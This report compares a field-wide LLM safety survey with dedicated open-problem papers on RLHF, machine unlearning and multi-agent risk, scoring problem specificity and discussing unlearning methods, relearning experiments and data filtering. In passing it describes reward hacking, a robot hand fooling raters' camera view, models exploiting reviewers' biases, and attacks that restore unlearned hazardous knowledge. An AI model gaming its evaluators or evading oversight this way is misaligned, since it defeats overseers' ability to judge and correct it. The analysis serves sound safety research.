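# Open-problem papers on single AI safety subjects compared with the matching sections of field-wide surveys

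## The papers and the four measures of depth

AI safety is the study of how AI systems come to cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers regularly publish lists of the field's open problems. A *field-wide survey* covers all of AI safety, while a *dedicated paper* covers one subject, such as a single training technique. Surveys give a few paragraphs or pages to subjects that also have dedicated papers, often with some of the same authors, so someone new to a subject might ask what the longer text adds. No published study appears to have compared the two, so the counts and scores that follow are new, and each comes with the rule used to produce it.

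The comparison sets one survey against three dedicated papers, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, machine unlearning and multi-agent risk.

### The four texts

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers the safety of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It appeared online in April 2024 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September; all counts here use the journal version. The survey has 42 authors and about 100 pages of main text. It is mainly for machine learning researchers, above all junior ones and newcomers to safety, and assumes roughly a first-year graduate student's knowledge. It organises the field into 18 "foundational challenges", obstacles that would make it very hard to assure safety if nobody overcame them. Thirteen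 are purely technical. Each challenge ends in numbered research questions, 214 altogether, each intended to be about the size of a dissertation.

The oldest of the dedicated papers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People rate the model's outputs. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings, and further training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In symbols, developers look for the parameters $w$ that maximise

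$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M_w}\big[R(y) + C(y)\big],$$

where $M_w$ is the model under training, $y$ is one of its outputs, $R(y)$ is the reward model's score for that output, and $C(y)$ is a correction term, for instance a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over outputs. What people want reaches the trained model only through $R$, so mistakes in the ratings, or in the fit to them, carry over.

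*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, first posted in July 2023 and revised that September) catalogues what goes wrong in RLHF. According to the paper, research and product teams already knew many of the flaws, but little public work had set them out. It aims to give industry practitioners a common stock of knowledge and researchers a list of open questions, and it also proposes standards for what companies should disclose about their use of RLHF. The paper is far shorter than the survey and is organized around individual named problems. It labels a problem *tractable* if better RLHF could reasonably deal with it and *fundamental* if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. For example, it classes human raters' careless mistakes as tractable and their inability to judge performance on difficult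 tasks well as fundamental. The paper calls the distinction soft and admits that some cases are marginal.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, while keeping its other abilities. Most research on it has been for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company's model may have memorised some of it. Safety researchers hope to use it to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Barez, Fu and colleagues (January 2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think it suits privacy much better, because a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. They wrote the paper to steer researchers towards realistic uses of unlearning and to mark where other approaches may be necessary. The paper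 is about a dozen pages long before the references and sorts the open problems into seven groups, including evaluation, relearning (the return of removed knowledge after a little further training) and knowledge with both good and bad uses. Within a group, the problems are mostly described in running prose, so it is not always clear where one ends and the next begins.

Multi-agent risk arises from the interaction of several AI systems, even if each is safe alone. For example, two self-driving cars may both know how to make way for an ambulance, but one has learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers only such risks, excluding any that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. The Cooperative AI Foundation issued it in February 2025 as its first technical report. It has 44 authors,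 and the main text ends on page 48. It classifies three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely, such as private information or dangerous feedback loops. Each of these ten headings has a definition, instances and directions for research. The overview table in the February 2025 version lists 40 directions, counting each entry in its last column as one. Hammond and colleagues do not single out one readership, but they say they tried to keep their research proposals narrow so that others could more easily contribute, which suggests they were aiming for questions much smaller than a dissertation.

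### Why not just count pages?

Anwar and colleagues spend about four pages on multi-agent safety, and Hammond and colleagues spend 48, about twelve times as many. But the executive summary and introduction in Hammond and colleagues' report open with the same sentence and cover much of the same ground. In the paper by Barez and colleagues, the open problems start only on the ninth page, after an overview of applications and existing methods, and fill fewer than four pages. Comparing total lengths therefore means comparing papers that include a good deal of introduction with a survey passage that has almost none.

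Page counts can also miss relevant text in the survey. Most of what Anwar and colleagues write about unlearning is in their section on finetuning, the further training that follows a model's initial general training. But question 65, in another part of the survey, is whether developers can build LLMs that excel in some domains and stay ignorant of dangerous ones, which is also an unlearning problem, or nearly one. The text to compare with a dedicated paper is therefore the whole *matching passage*, meaning everything in the survey on that paper's subject, wherever it appears.

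This report uses four measures of depth instead of length: how specific the stated problems are, what evidence the authors cite, what limits they admit, and how later work cites them.

### Specificity, with one question scored

A *stated problem* is the smallest open problem, question or research direction that a text sets out separately. In the survey that is a numbered question, in the RLHF paper a labelled problem, in the multi-agent report a named direction. Each stated problem gets a specificity score from 0 to 4, with one point for each of these that it names:

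- the method or system to study
- what to measure
- what result would answer it
- existing work to start from

This report uses its own scale, which nobody has validated. For the survey, the score covers each question and its background passage. Anwar and colleagues print the two separately, whereas the dedicated papers tend to run them together, so scoring the question alone would penalise the survey for its layout.

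Question 71 lies outside all three subjects and makes a convenient test. In it Anwar and colleagues ask for "static dataset auditing techniques to identify harmful data of various types", and whether existing techniques, such as those of Elazar and colleagues (2023), can be extended to do this. The background is that LLMs learn from collections of internet text far too large for anyone to check by hand. Elazar and colleagues search such collections with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a piece of text. Identical passages have identical fingerprints, so software can count how often a passage occurs without comparing every pair. This works well for finding duplicates, or for finding test questions that have leaked into the training data. It does not help with a harmful passage in fresh wording, and Anwar and colleagues suggest extending the technique with measures of semantic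 similarity, that is, closeness in meaning. (Auditing is "static" when it looks only at the data. A "dynamic" audit also uses information about how training on the data proceeds.)

The question scores 2, with one point for its method and one for the existing work. It gets no point for what to measure, because "harmful data of various types" is not a quantity, and it is unclear from the question and its background whether a researcher should count missed passages, false alarms or something else. It also gets no point for a result that would settle the question, because none is given.

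Another reader could raise the score to 3 by counting semantic similarity as the thing to measure, and a stricter one could lower it to 1 by objecting that static auditing is a family of techniques and not a method. A one-point gap on one question therefore means very little, and only a consistent difference over many stated problems deserves attention.

An invented problem shows what would score a 4. A researcher would extend the search tool of Elazar and colleagues to paraphrases, plant a thousand known harmful passages in a training set, and measure what share the tool finds. The problem would count as solved if the tool found at least 95 percent of them with fewer than one false alarm per hundred hits. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example would score a 4 because a researcher could finish the task and know it was finished.

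The scale is biased, and not always in favour of the dedicated papers. Casper and colleagues mostly state flaws in RLHF, and even a well-documented flaw seldom comes with a result that would answer it. Anwar and colleagues describe their questions as fairly open-ended, and they have a reason, since a dissertation topic whose measure and end point are already fixed leaves the student little to decide. A low score means that a problem is vaguer, and whether that makes it a worse problem depends on who is going to work on it.

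### Evidence, limits and later citation

The measure of evidence is how much a paper tells the reader about what its cited studies found, not how many studies it cites. For example, the RLHF paper by Casper and colleagues and the survey by Anwar and colleagues both cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues. The RLHF paper reports that people who checked a model's summaries of passages missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The survey cites the study for a one-sentence suggestion that LLMs could help human evaluators do better. Both uses are legitimate and count as one reference each, but only the first tells the reader what the study found.

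Stated limits are what researchers say their paper leaves out or claims only tentatively. They are part of depth because someone choosing a research topic needs to know whether a problem is missing from the field or only from the paper's list. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, say their paper is not a comprehensive survey of any one area, so a problem's absence from it is weak evidence that nobody has thought of that problem.

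Later citation measures how other researchers used a text. The raw total is the least informative part of this measure. It favours older work, and the RLHF paper came out eighteen months before the unlearning paper. It also counts a paper that takes up one particular problem the same as a paper that only needs a reference for the general claim that LLMs carry risks. Readers can usually tell the two apart from the *citation context*, the sentence that contains the citation. This distinction matters a good deal for a survey of 18 challenges, since a paper may cite it for reasons unrelated to RLHF, unlearning or groups of agents.

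### Shared authors and cross-references

The survey is not independent of any of the dedicated papers.

| Subject of the dedicated paper | Number of authors | Authors who also signed the survey |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 32 | Anwar, Casper, Hase, Korbak, Krueger, Langosco, Rando |
| Machine unlearning | 19 | Casper, Hernandez-Orallo, Krueger, Torr |
| Multi-agent risk | 44 | Chan, Foerster, Hammond, Kasirzadeh, Motwani, Schroeder de Witt |

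Stephen Casper and David Krueger co-authored the survey, the RLHF paper and the unlearning paper. The multi-agent report shares no authors with the other two dedicated papers. Because of the shared authors, agreement between the survey and a dedicated paper that a problem is important is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. But when the same people wrote both a short and a long treatment of a subject, omissions from the short one are unlikely to be due to ignorance.

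This applies most strongly to RLHF. Usman Anwar, the survey's lead author, co-wrote the RLHF paper. Casper, who shares first authorship of the RLHF paper with Xander Davies, is a major contributor to the survey according to its author list, as are Javier Rando and Peter Hase. In footnote 10, in the section on finetuning, Anwar and colleagues recommend the RLHF paper as a "complementary discussion" of the method's limitations, and they cite its section on human feedback in a later passage on paid human evaluators. The survey's brevity on RLHF looks partly like a division of labour, since the RLHF paper's longer list already existed and several of the survey's authors had helped to write it.

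The unlearning paper by Barez and colleagues is less closely tied to the survey than their four shared authors suggest. According to its contribution statement, Casper gave technical feedback and helped with copyediting, while Krueger and Jose Hernandez-Orallo gave feedback and advice. The statement lists no task for Philip Torr. The January 2025 version cites neither the survey nor the RLHF paper. The gap in publication dates complicates the comparison more. Part of what the unlearning paper adds comes from experiments published too late for the survey to include, such as one that Deeb and Roger posted in October 2024, a month after the survey's journal version.

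The multi-agent report and the survey cite each other, even though the report came out after the survey, in February 2025. Section 2.6 of the survey twice cites a "Hammond et al., 2024", once pointing to its section 3.6 for behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. Section 3.6 of the report covers emergent agency, so the citation almost certainly refers to a draft of the report. Lewis Hammond, the report's lead author, also co-wrote the survey and could have supplied the draft.

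Hammond and colleagues cite the survey several times in return, mostly as an example of work on single systems. For instance, they cite it to support the claim that making even one advanced AI system safe is far from a solved problem, and they place it among surveys that focus primarily on individual systems. That description fits the survey as a whole but leaves out the nine questions on multi-agent safety in its section 2.6. Shared authors are weaker evidence of shared views here than in the other cases because, according to a note on the report's title page, there are so many authors that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

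## Machine unlearning in the survey and in its own paper

Anwar and colleagues discuss unlearning mainly in section 3.2.4 of the survey, on making targeted changes to an LLM's behaviour. The section's first paragraph covers ways of editing a model, and the other two cover unlearning in 205 words, citing 12 works. (All word counts here leave out references in brackets.) Anwar and colleagues report that methods based on finetuning can make an LLM forget a domain of knowledge but sometimes leave part of it behind. They think it is still unclear whether unlearning is a competitive way to make models safer. They add that existing studies remove specific facts, and that the field also needs ways to change a model's broader capabilities. The last paragraph ends with a list of what a good unlearning method should do.

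The rest of the matching passage is scattered:

- Section 3.2.1 gives a reason to expect trouble. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, but pretrained LLMs resist this unusually well, and a skill that seems lost comes back with special prompting or a little finetuning.
- Section 3.2.5 deals with harmful capabilities that developers do not know their model has. It suggests compressing the model, or training a new one to imitate it, because a compressed version of GPT-4 was much worse at reading ciphers.
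- Section 3.1.5 has one sentence on pretraining models so that developers can delete things from them more easily later.
- Section 2.7.2 has two sentences on the selectively ignorant LLMs of question 65, under the name "savants".

With these passages, the paragraph on editing and six numbered questions (65, 76, 78, 82, 83 and 84), the survey has about 1,100 words on unlearning, counting sections 2.7, 3.1 and 3.2. The open problems in the paper by Barez and colleagues take up roughly 1,900 words, counted the same way, which is less than twice as many. The survey has more on unlearning than it seems to, because the two paragraphs devoted to the subject contain only about a fifth of the material.

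### Four uses and seven methods

Barez and colleagues list four application areas for unlearning in their introduction and four in section 2. Both lists include hazardous knowledge, a model's values and privacy. The introduction's other area is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Section 2 covers jailbreaks under hazardous knowledge and lists verification and governance as its other area.

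The unlearning paper favors unlearning for privacy partly because the data to remove are specific and identifiable. It doubts that targeted removal can reliably change a model's values, which it says emerge from the model's broader knowledge. It also describes a use that the survey's passage does not mention. Developers might remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as the known biases of the people who review its answers, because a model with bad goals could exploit that knowledge.

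The two texts differ most on methods. The survey's two paragraphs mention finetuning-based unlearning and give three references without explaining any of them. Barez and colleagues describe how seven methods work and list an advantage, a limitation and an example of each in a table.

*Gradient ascent* is the simplest. Ordinary training adjusts a model so that it assigns a high probability to the text it sees, which means making the following loss small:

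$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log M(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt or the start of a text, $y$ is what follows, and $M(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of $y$ after $x$. For unlearning, $D_f$ is the collection of texts to forget, and the developer raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on them instead of lowering it. Each training step makes the small change to the model's parameters that raises $\mathcal{L}$ fastest. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.5, 4.6 when the probability is 0.01, and 9.2 when it is 0.0001.

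The loss has no maximum, so the formula gives no stopping point for training. Training also changes parameters that the model uses for unrelated text, so performance on that text suffers too. The table lists failure to unlearn and "catastrophic collapse" as limitations of gradient ascent. A common remedy is to maximise $\mathcal{L}(D_f) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D_r)$, where $D_r$ is text the model should still handle well and $\alpha$ is the weight on its loss. Researchers have also tried changing only the parameters most related to the target.

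*Representation misdirection* works on the inside of the model. An LLM processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, a representation, on to the next. The method has three steps. The developer picks a layer, draws a fixed random vector $r$, and then trains the model to make this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\|h(x) - r\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

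Here $h(x)$ is the representation of the text $x$ in the model under training, and $h_0(x)$ is the one in the original model. The first term pushes the representations of hazardous text towards noise, so that later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. Barez and colleagues describe a version by Li and colleagues (2024) in which the change happens after the eighth layer.

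They report that the method may fail when the hazardous representation is larger than the noise. More worryingly, they also report that much of the effect seems to come from noise that appears whenever the model detects a hazardous context. In that case, the training would only have blocked access to the knowledge, which would still be in the model.

The other five methods get shorter treatment. For a *task vector*, the developer trains a copy of the model on the hazardous text, which gives parameters $\theta_f$, and subtracts the change from the original parameters: $\theta' = \theta - (\theta_f - \theta)$. *Model editing* alters the parts of the model that seem to hold the knowledge. *Adversarial training* trains the model to unlearn while its internals are being disturbed. *Finetuning on curated data* trains it to give replacement answers, such as "I don't know". With *in-context learning*,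 the developer leaves the parameters unchanged and tells the model in its prompt not to use the knowledge. Anwar and colleagues mention the same technique for editing models, but only as a "strong yet trivial baseline" that better methods should beat. That seems the better way to view it when the aim is to remove knowledge.

### Nearly the same criteria

Anwar and colleagues fit their criteria for good unlearning into one sentence. Barez and colleagues set theirs out in a table. Side by side they look like this:

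| What unlearning should do | Anwar and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work beyond the examples used | In novel circumstances | For other wordings of the forgotten text |
| Spare other abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Withstand relearning | Through finetuning or through material in the prompt | Knowledge should be hard to restore |
| Withstand attacks | Jailbreaks | Attacks that reveal training data |
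| Beat a simple baseline | Yes, such as an instruction in the prompt | Not listed |
| Be cheap | Not listed | Yes, in computation and time |

Four of the six criteria are on both lists. Links between the papers help explain the overlap. Anwar and colleagues take their criteria from a 2024 study by Lynch and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also cite, and Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers.

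The row on attacks obscures a difference between the two papers. The attacks in the later paper's table are *membership inference*, which tests whether a given text was in the training data, and *model inversion*, which tries to reconstruct that data. Both matter for privacy, but someone worried about chemical weapons has little reason to care which documents the model learned from if it still gives the answer. The survey's criterion is therefore closer to the unlearning paper's subject than the paper's own table is. Barez and colleagues partly correct this in the text below the table, where they call such simple metrics unsuitable for real safety uses and ask for adversarial evaluation.

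### How specific are the open problems?

Section 4 of the unlearning paper begins with the three groups of open problems already named: evaluation, relearning, and knowledge with both good and bad uses. The fourth group is about context, since a security professional may need details that a developer wants to keep from others. This group also includes the point that a model that no longer understands a vulnerability may be unable to recognise and avoid it in its own work. The fifth covers interventions on individual parts of the network, and the sixth covers repeated unlearning, where each request starts from a model that earlier requests have already made worse. The seventh is about unlearning interfering with other safety measures.

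The table below gives specificity scores for all six survey questions in the matching passage and for one problem from each of the dedicated paper's seven groups. I chose the problem that would score highest in each group, which favours the dedicated paper. Background text counts towards the scores for both documents.

| Stated problem | Method | Measure | Result | Earlier work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
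| Survey, 65: LLM savants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Survey, 76: pretraining that blocks harmful tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Survey, 78: why LLMs resist forgetting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 82: unlearning of knowledge and capabilities | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 83: benchmarks for targeted changes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Survey, 84: removing unknown capabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper, evaluation: checking unlearning from the model's internals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
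| Paper, relearning: unlearning that withstands tampering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper, dual use: stopping harmful combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper, context: access that depends on the user | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper, network parts: limiting side effects on connected parts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper, repetition: balancing several unlearning goals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper, interactions: automated unlearning with human oversight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

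The survey's questions average 2.3 and the paper's problems 2.0, which is no difference worth mentioning on a scale this rough.

The score for Question 82 depends on whether the background paragraphs count. Anwar and colleagues ask whether unlearning can be used or extended "to precisely remove knowledge and capabilities from an LLM". The question alone would get one point, for naming a method. The background paragraphs add two more, for giving criteria to measure and studies to start from. It gets no point for a result because none of the criteria has a threshold. Nothing else in the table gets that point either, since neither text specifies when a problem would count as solved.

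Some of the directions in the dedicated paper are very general. One of the nine in the group on network parts is "developing formal verification methods to ensure modifications stay within safety bounds", which is hard to act on without knowing which methods or which bounds. The problem that scores zero is harder to judge. The paper's main argument depends on it, and a vague question may be all that anybody could have written about it at the time.

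Section 4 cites 36 works, or about one for every 50 words, while the survey's two paragraphs cite one for every 17 words. More than half of the citations in section 4 are in the groups on evaluation and relearning. Neither section 4 nor the survey's two paragraphs include any numerical experimental results.

### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

Barez and colleagues base their central argument on a distinction between knowledge and capabilities. They use "knowledge" to mean information that is typically localised, such as a fact. A capability combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, so it is spread across much of the model. Unlearning starts from a collection of examples to forget. A developer can include a hazardous fact in that collection, but a capability may depend on facts that are each harmless and useful for other things. Removing those facts would also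 remove their beneficial uses, while keeping them may allow the model to recombine them. For example, a model that has unlearned certain security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts.

This is plausible. A good cook who forgets a recipe can often reconstruct it from knowing how the ingredients behave. Anwar and colleagues drew the same distinction in two sentences, but only to say that work on capabilities was missing. Barez and colleagues give a reason to think such work may fail, which is the most important point in their paper that the survey lacks.

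But they offer very little evidence for it. The group on the argument is about 100 words long and cites two works, both unlearning benchmarks. They give no reference for the sentence that describes harmful capabilities emerging from harmless knowledge, or for the introduction's claim that models may reconstruct chemical synthesis routes. In the seventh group, they write that models which have unlearned hazardous knowledge "may develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect". They then treat this possibility as a sign that knowledge is more entangled than researchers had thought, but cite no study in which a model developed such pathways.

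They do cite experiments that support a related claim, that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it from the model. One of these studies is Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), whose design shows what such experiments can and cannot prove.

Deeb and Roger begin with a precise definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters after training, and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if

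$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who examined the model after unlearning could do no better than guess. Nobody can calculate this directly for an LLM, so Deeb and Roger built an indirect test.

They assembled sets of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They mainly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available LLM. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, which was 157 multiple-choice questions. Since the facts are independent, the retraining could not have taught the model the answers, so any knowledge it recovered must have remained in the model after unlearning.

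The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88 percent for all three methods tested: gradient ascent with an added loss term for text the model should retain, representation misdirection, and training on wrong answers. These results are for versions of the methods that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent.

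A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing among four options gets about 25 percent right. If the original model got 70 percent right, guessing would give a recovery rate of 36 percent. The 88 percent is far above any such minimum.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in an extra round of finetuning. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent. Researchers who teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore be overestimating how well their method works.

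None of this shows that a model can rebuild a capability. Deeb and Roger chose facts that nobody could work out from the others, which ruled out the process that Barez and colleagues fear. Deeb and Roger also warn that their test does not cover capabilities, because a skill such as coding is hard to split into independent parts. Barez and colleagues cite the study three times but mention neither the 88 percent nor this limit. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) would fit their argument better, because it is about models that can supply harmful information without having learned it, but they cite it only among techniques for extracting unlearned knowledge.

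The survey was also early to report a related finding, that a small amount of finetuning can bring back what a model seemed to have lost. Section 3.2.1 cites five studies from 2023 that showed this. They were about finetuning in general, not unlearning, but they made the later results unsurprising.

### Unlearning and filtering since 2025

Relearning remains a problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July of that year, reports that finetuning on small datasets can still rapidly recover forgotten knowledge. Part of the explanation it gives concerns negative preference optimisation, a relative of gradient ascent that is less prone to collapse. This method leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, a point where even small changes to the parameters undo the unlearning. The proposed repair is to train for the worst case:

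$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}_u(\theta + \delta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_u$ is low when unlearning has worked, and $\delta$ is a small parameter change like those relearning would make. The training looks for parameters that keep $\mathcal{L}_u$ low even after the most damaging such change. The July survey still cites a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning. Barez and colleagues cite the same study, so their evidence on relearning, at least, is still current.

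*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another method of this kind and evaluates it only against relearning. It warns that practitioners may rely too heavily on unlearning as a complete guarantee, and recommends adding independent audits, access controls and monitoring. Barez and colleagues had reached the same view in their conclusion, calling unlearning one component of a broader safety framework.

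*K-Bench* (September 2026) tests thirteen unlearning methods and divides the field into methods that change a model's weights and methods that intervene while it runs. Changing the weights can badly damage general ability. Intervening at run time avoids this but may suppress the output while leaving the knowledge intact. Barez and colleagues had most of this in their table twenty months earlier.

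The largest advance came from keeping hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training LLMs with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Software first searched every document for listed terms related to dangerous biology. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed without further checks. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others, which made up 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, used for the final phase of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

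The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored roughly at chance on one version of a hazardous biology test, in which the model does not see the answer options together. O'Brien and colleagues continued training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The models resisted relearning this material better than any of the alternatives they compared. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

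Filtering has limits. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did slightly worse than models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to representation misdirection. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt.

These results bear on the argument about rebuilding but don't settle it, and O'Brien and colleagues did not set out to test it. Their models had seen plenty of harmless science and still could not supply the hazardous facts, so there was no sign that they had reconstructed those facts. But the benchmark tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues say that it does not measure dangerous capabilities directly. The models' success when given passages in the prompt suggests that the general skill needed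 to use hazardous information survived the filtering, which is closer to what Barez and colleagues had in mind.

Of the two earlier texts, the survey pointed more clearly towards this work. In section 2.7.2, right after mentioning unlearning, Anwar and colleagues write that modifications to pretraining "may prove more promising". A generally competent model that is ignorant of dangerous biology is also very nearly the savant described in question 65. Barez and colleagues ask for alternative approaches to capability control but do not name training data filtering among them.

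The survey deserves only moderate credit for this, because its remark is half a sentence long, comes with no evidence, and refers to a section that discusses several changes to pretraining. That section calls existing filters insufficient because simple rules and narrow classifiers miss text whose harm depends on context and remove a disproportionate amount of text from and about marginalised groups. It is more about harmful language than hazardous science, for which a list of technical terms works better as a filter. There is no sign that O'Brien and colleagues got the idea from the survey, though Casper and Tomasz Korbak worked on both papers.

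O'Brien and colleagues also give a more concrete answer to the problem of context than Barez and colleagues do. A company could leave hazardous knowledge out of its model, keep it in a separate database, and let the model search that database only when working for a trusted user. This would work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for one that anybody can download.

Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering the data and pretraining again as impractical because the datasets are so large. But the filter takes little compute, so this objection doesn't hold for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway. A developer with an existing model would have to repeat the entire training run, which still takes much more compute than unlearning.

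## Reinforcement learning from human feedback in the survey and in its own paper

The survey has a section that deals with unlearning, but none that deals with RLHF. No heading in its table of contents names the method, even though Anwar and colleagues call finetuning on feedback from people or other LLMs the primary way of making an LLM's responses safe. Their material on RLHF lies in at least six of the 18 challenges. These parts are closest to the RLHF paper:

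- Section 3.1.4 is about using people's preferences during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues (2023) put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence of the training text, based on an estimate of what people would prefer. The model learns from all of the text, and developers then have it continue from the "good" marker only.
- Section 3.2.1 asks what finetuning changes. Several studies suggest that it adds only a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining. Lin and colleagues (2023) found that it affected very few tokens, mostly those for safety disclaimers and conversational style.
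- Section 3.2.2 is about generalisation. Finetuning in English carries over to many other languages, but can fail for less common ones or for text in an encoding such as base64. Clymer and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data.
- Section 3.2.3 is about training a model on prompts that made it misbehave. Developers usually have few such prompts, so the model may learn some accidental feature of them.
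- Section 3.3.5 covers the faults of human raters in about 170 words.
- Section 3.3.7 covers *scalable oversight*, which means ways of judging AI work that is too hard for people to judge unaided. Most proposals split a hard task into easier parts, and most real tasks don't split cleanly.

Other passages are less directly about RLHF. Section 3.3.4 covers LLMs that judge other LLMs, and section 3.6.2 covers attackers who tamper with training data. In section 4.1, Anwar and colleagues suspect that developers infer people's values from their choices between outputs largely because this suits the algorithms. At least 15 numbered questions concern RLHF or something close to it (74, 77, 79–81, 91–94, 96, 97, 127, 128, 135 and 140), but only question 127 names it. A newcomer who checked the table of contents would think the survey had left RLHF out, unless they found the footnote recommending the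 RLHF paper.

### Three steps and 23 problems

Casper and colleagues build their paper around a model of RLHF with three steps. In the first, developers collect feedback:

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model before RLHF, and $x_i$ is a sample of one or more of its outputs. The feedback $y_i$, for instance "the first answer is better", depends on the person $\mathcal{H}$, the sample and random noise $\epsilon_i$.

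The second step fits the reward model $\hat{r}_\phi$ to this feedback by making the following loss small:

$$L(\phi) = \lambda_r(\phi) + \sum_{(x,\,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \ell\big(\hat{r}_\phi(x),\, y\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of samples $x$ with their feedback $y$, $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting the feedback badly, and $\lambda_r$ is a correction that discourages the reward model from fitting accidents of the data. When the feedback consists of comparisons, developers commonly use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

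$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}(a) - \hat{r}(b))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 percent and a gap of 3 makes it 95 percent.

In the third step, developers train the model, which the paper calls the *policy*, to maximise $J(w)$. This quantity, introduced at the start of the report, is the average reward plus a correction $C(y)$.

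The headings in section 3 of the paper give 23 problems, 13 tractable and 10 fundamental, and each belongs to a step or to the combination of the last two:

| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | Choosing representative raters; raters' harmful biases; raters who poison the data; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; biased choice of examples | Tasks too hard to judge; raters who can be misled; cost against quality; rich against efficient feedback |
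| Fitting the reward model | Evaluating reward models | Representing one person's values; representing a diverse society; reward models that generalise badly; reward hacking |
| Training the policy | Making reinforcement learning work well; attacks on the trained model; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Poor behaviour in deployment despite correct rewards; power-seeking |
| Training both models together | Shifts in the data; overfitting to the reward model | None |

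*Reward hacking* means that a model earns a high reward without doing what people wanted.

Problems can occur at each step even if the earlier steps went well. A reward model can generalise badly even if every rating was correct, and a policy can learn the wrong goal even if every reward was correct. Fixing the ratings may therefore solve only the problems in the top row of the table. The survey's passages on these problems are scattered and don't order them by step. They also omit two of the paper's subjects: raters who see only part of the situation, and the difficulties of training the reward model and the policy together.

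An appendix to the RLHF paper corrects the first equation, which assumes a single person with fixed values who sees everything. The corrected version is

$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\ \mathcal{H}_j,\ c_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}_j$ is a person drawn from a varied population, $c_i$ is the context in which they give feedback, and $v$ turns the output into whatever that person sees. The function $v$ matters more than it may seem to. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. It looked right in $v(x)$ and was wrong in $x$.

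### How firm are the labels?

Fundamental problems are those that better RLHF cannot overcome. Casper and colleagues write in one sentence that RLHF could fully address them, but they clearly left out a "not", because their discussion section says the opposite.

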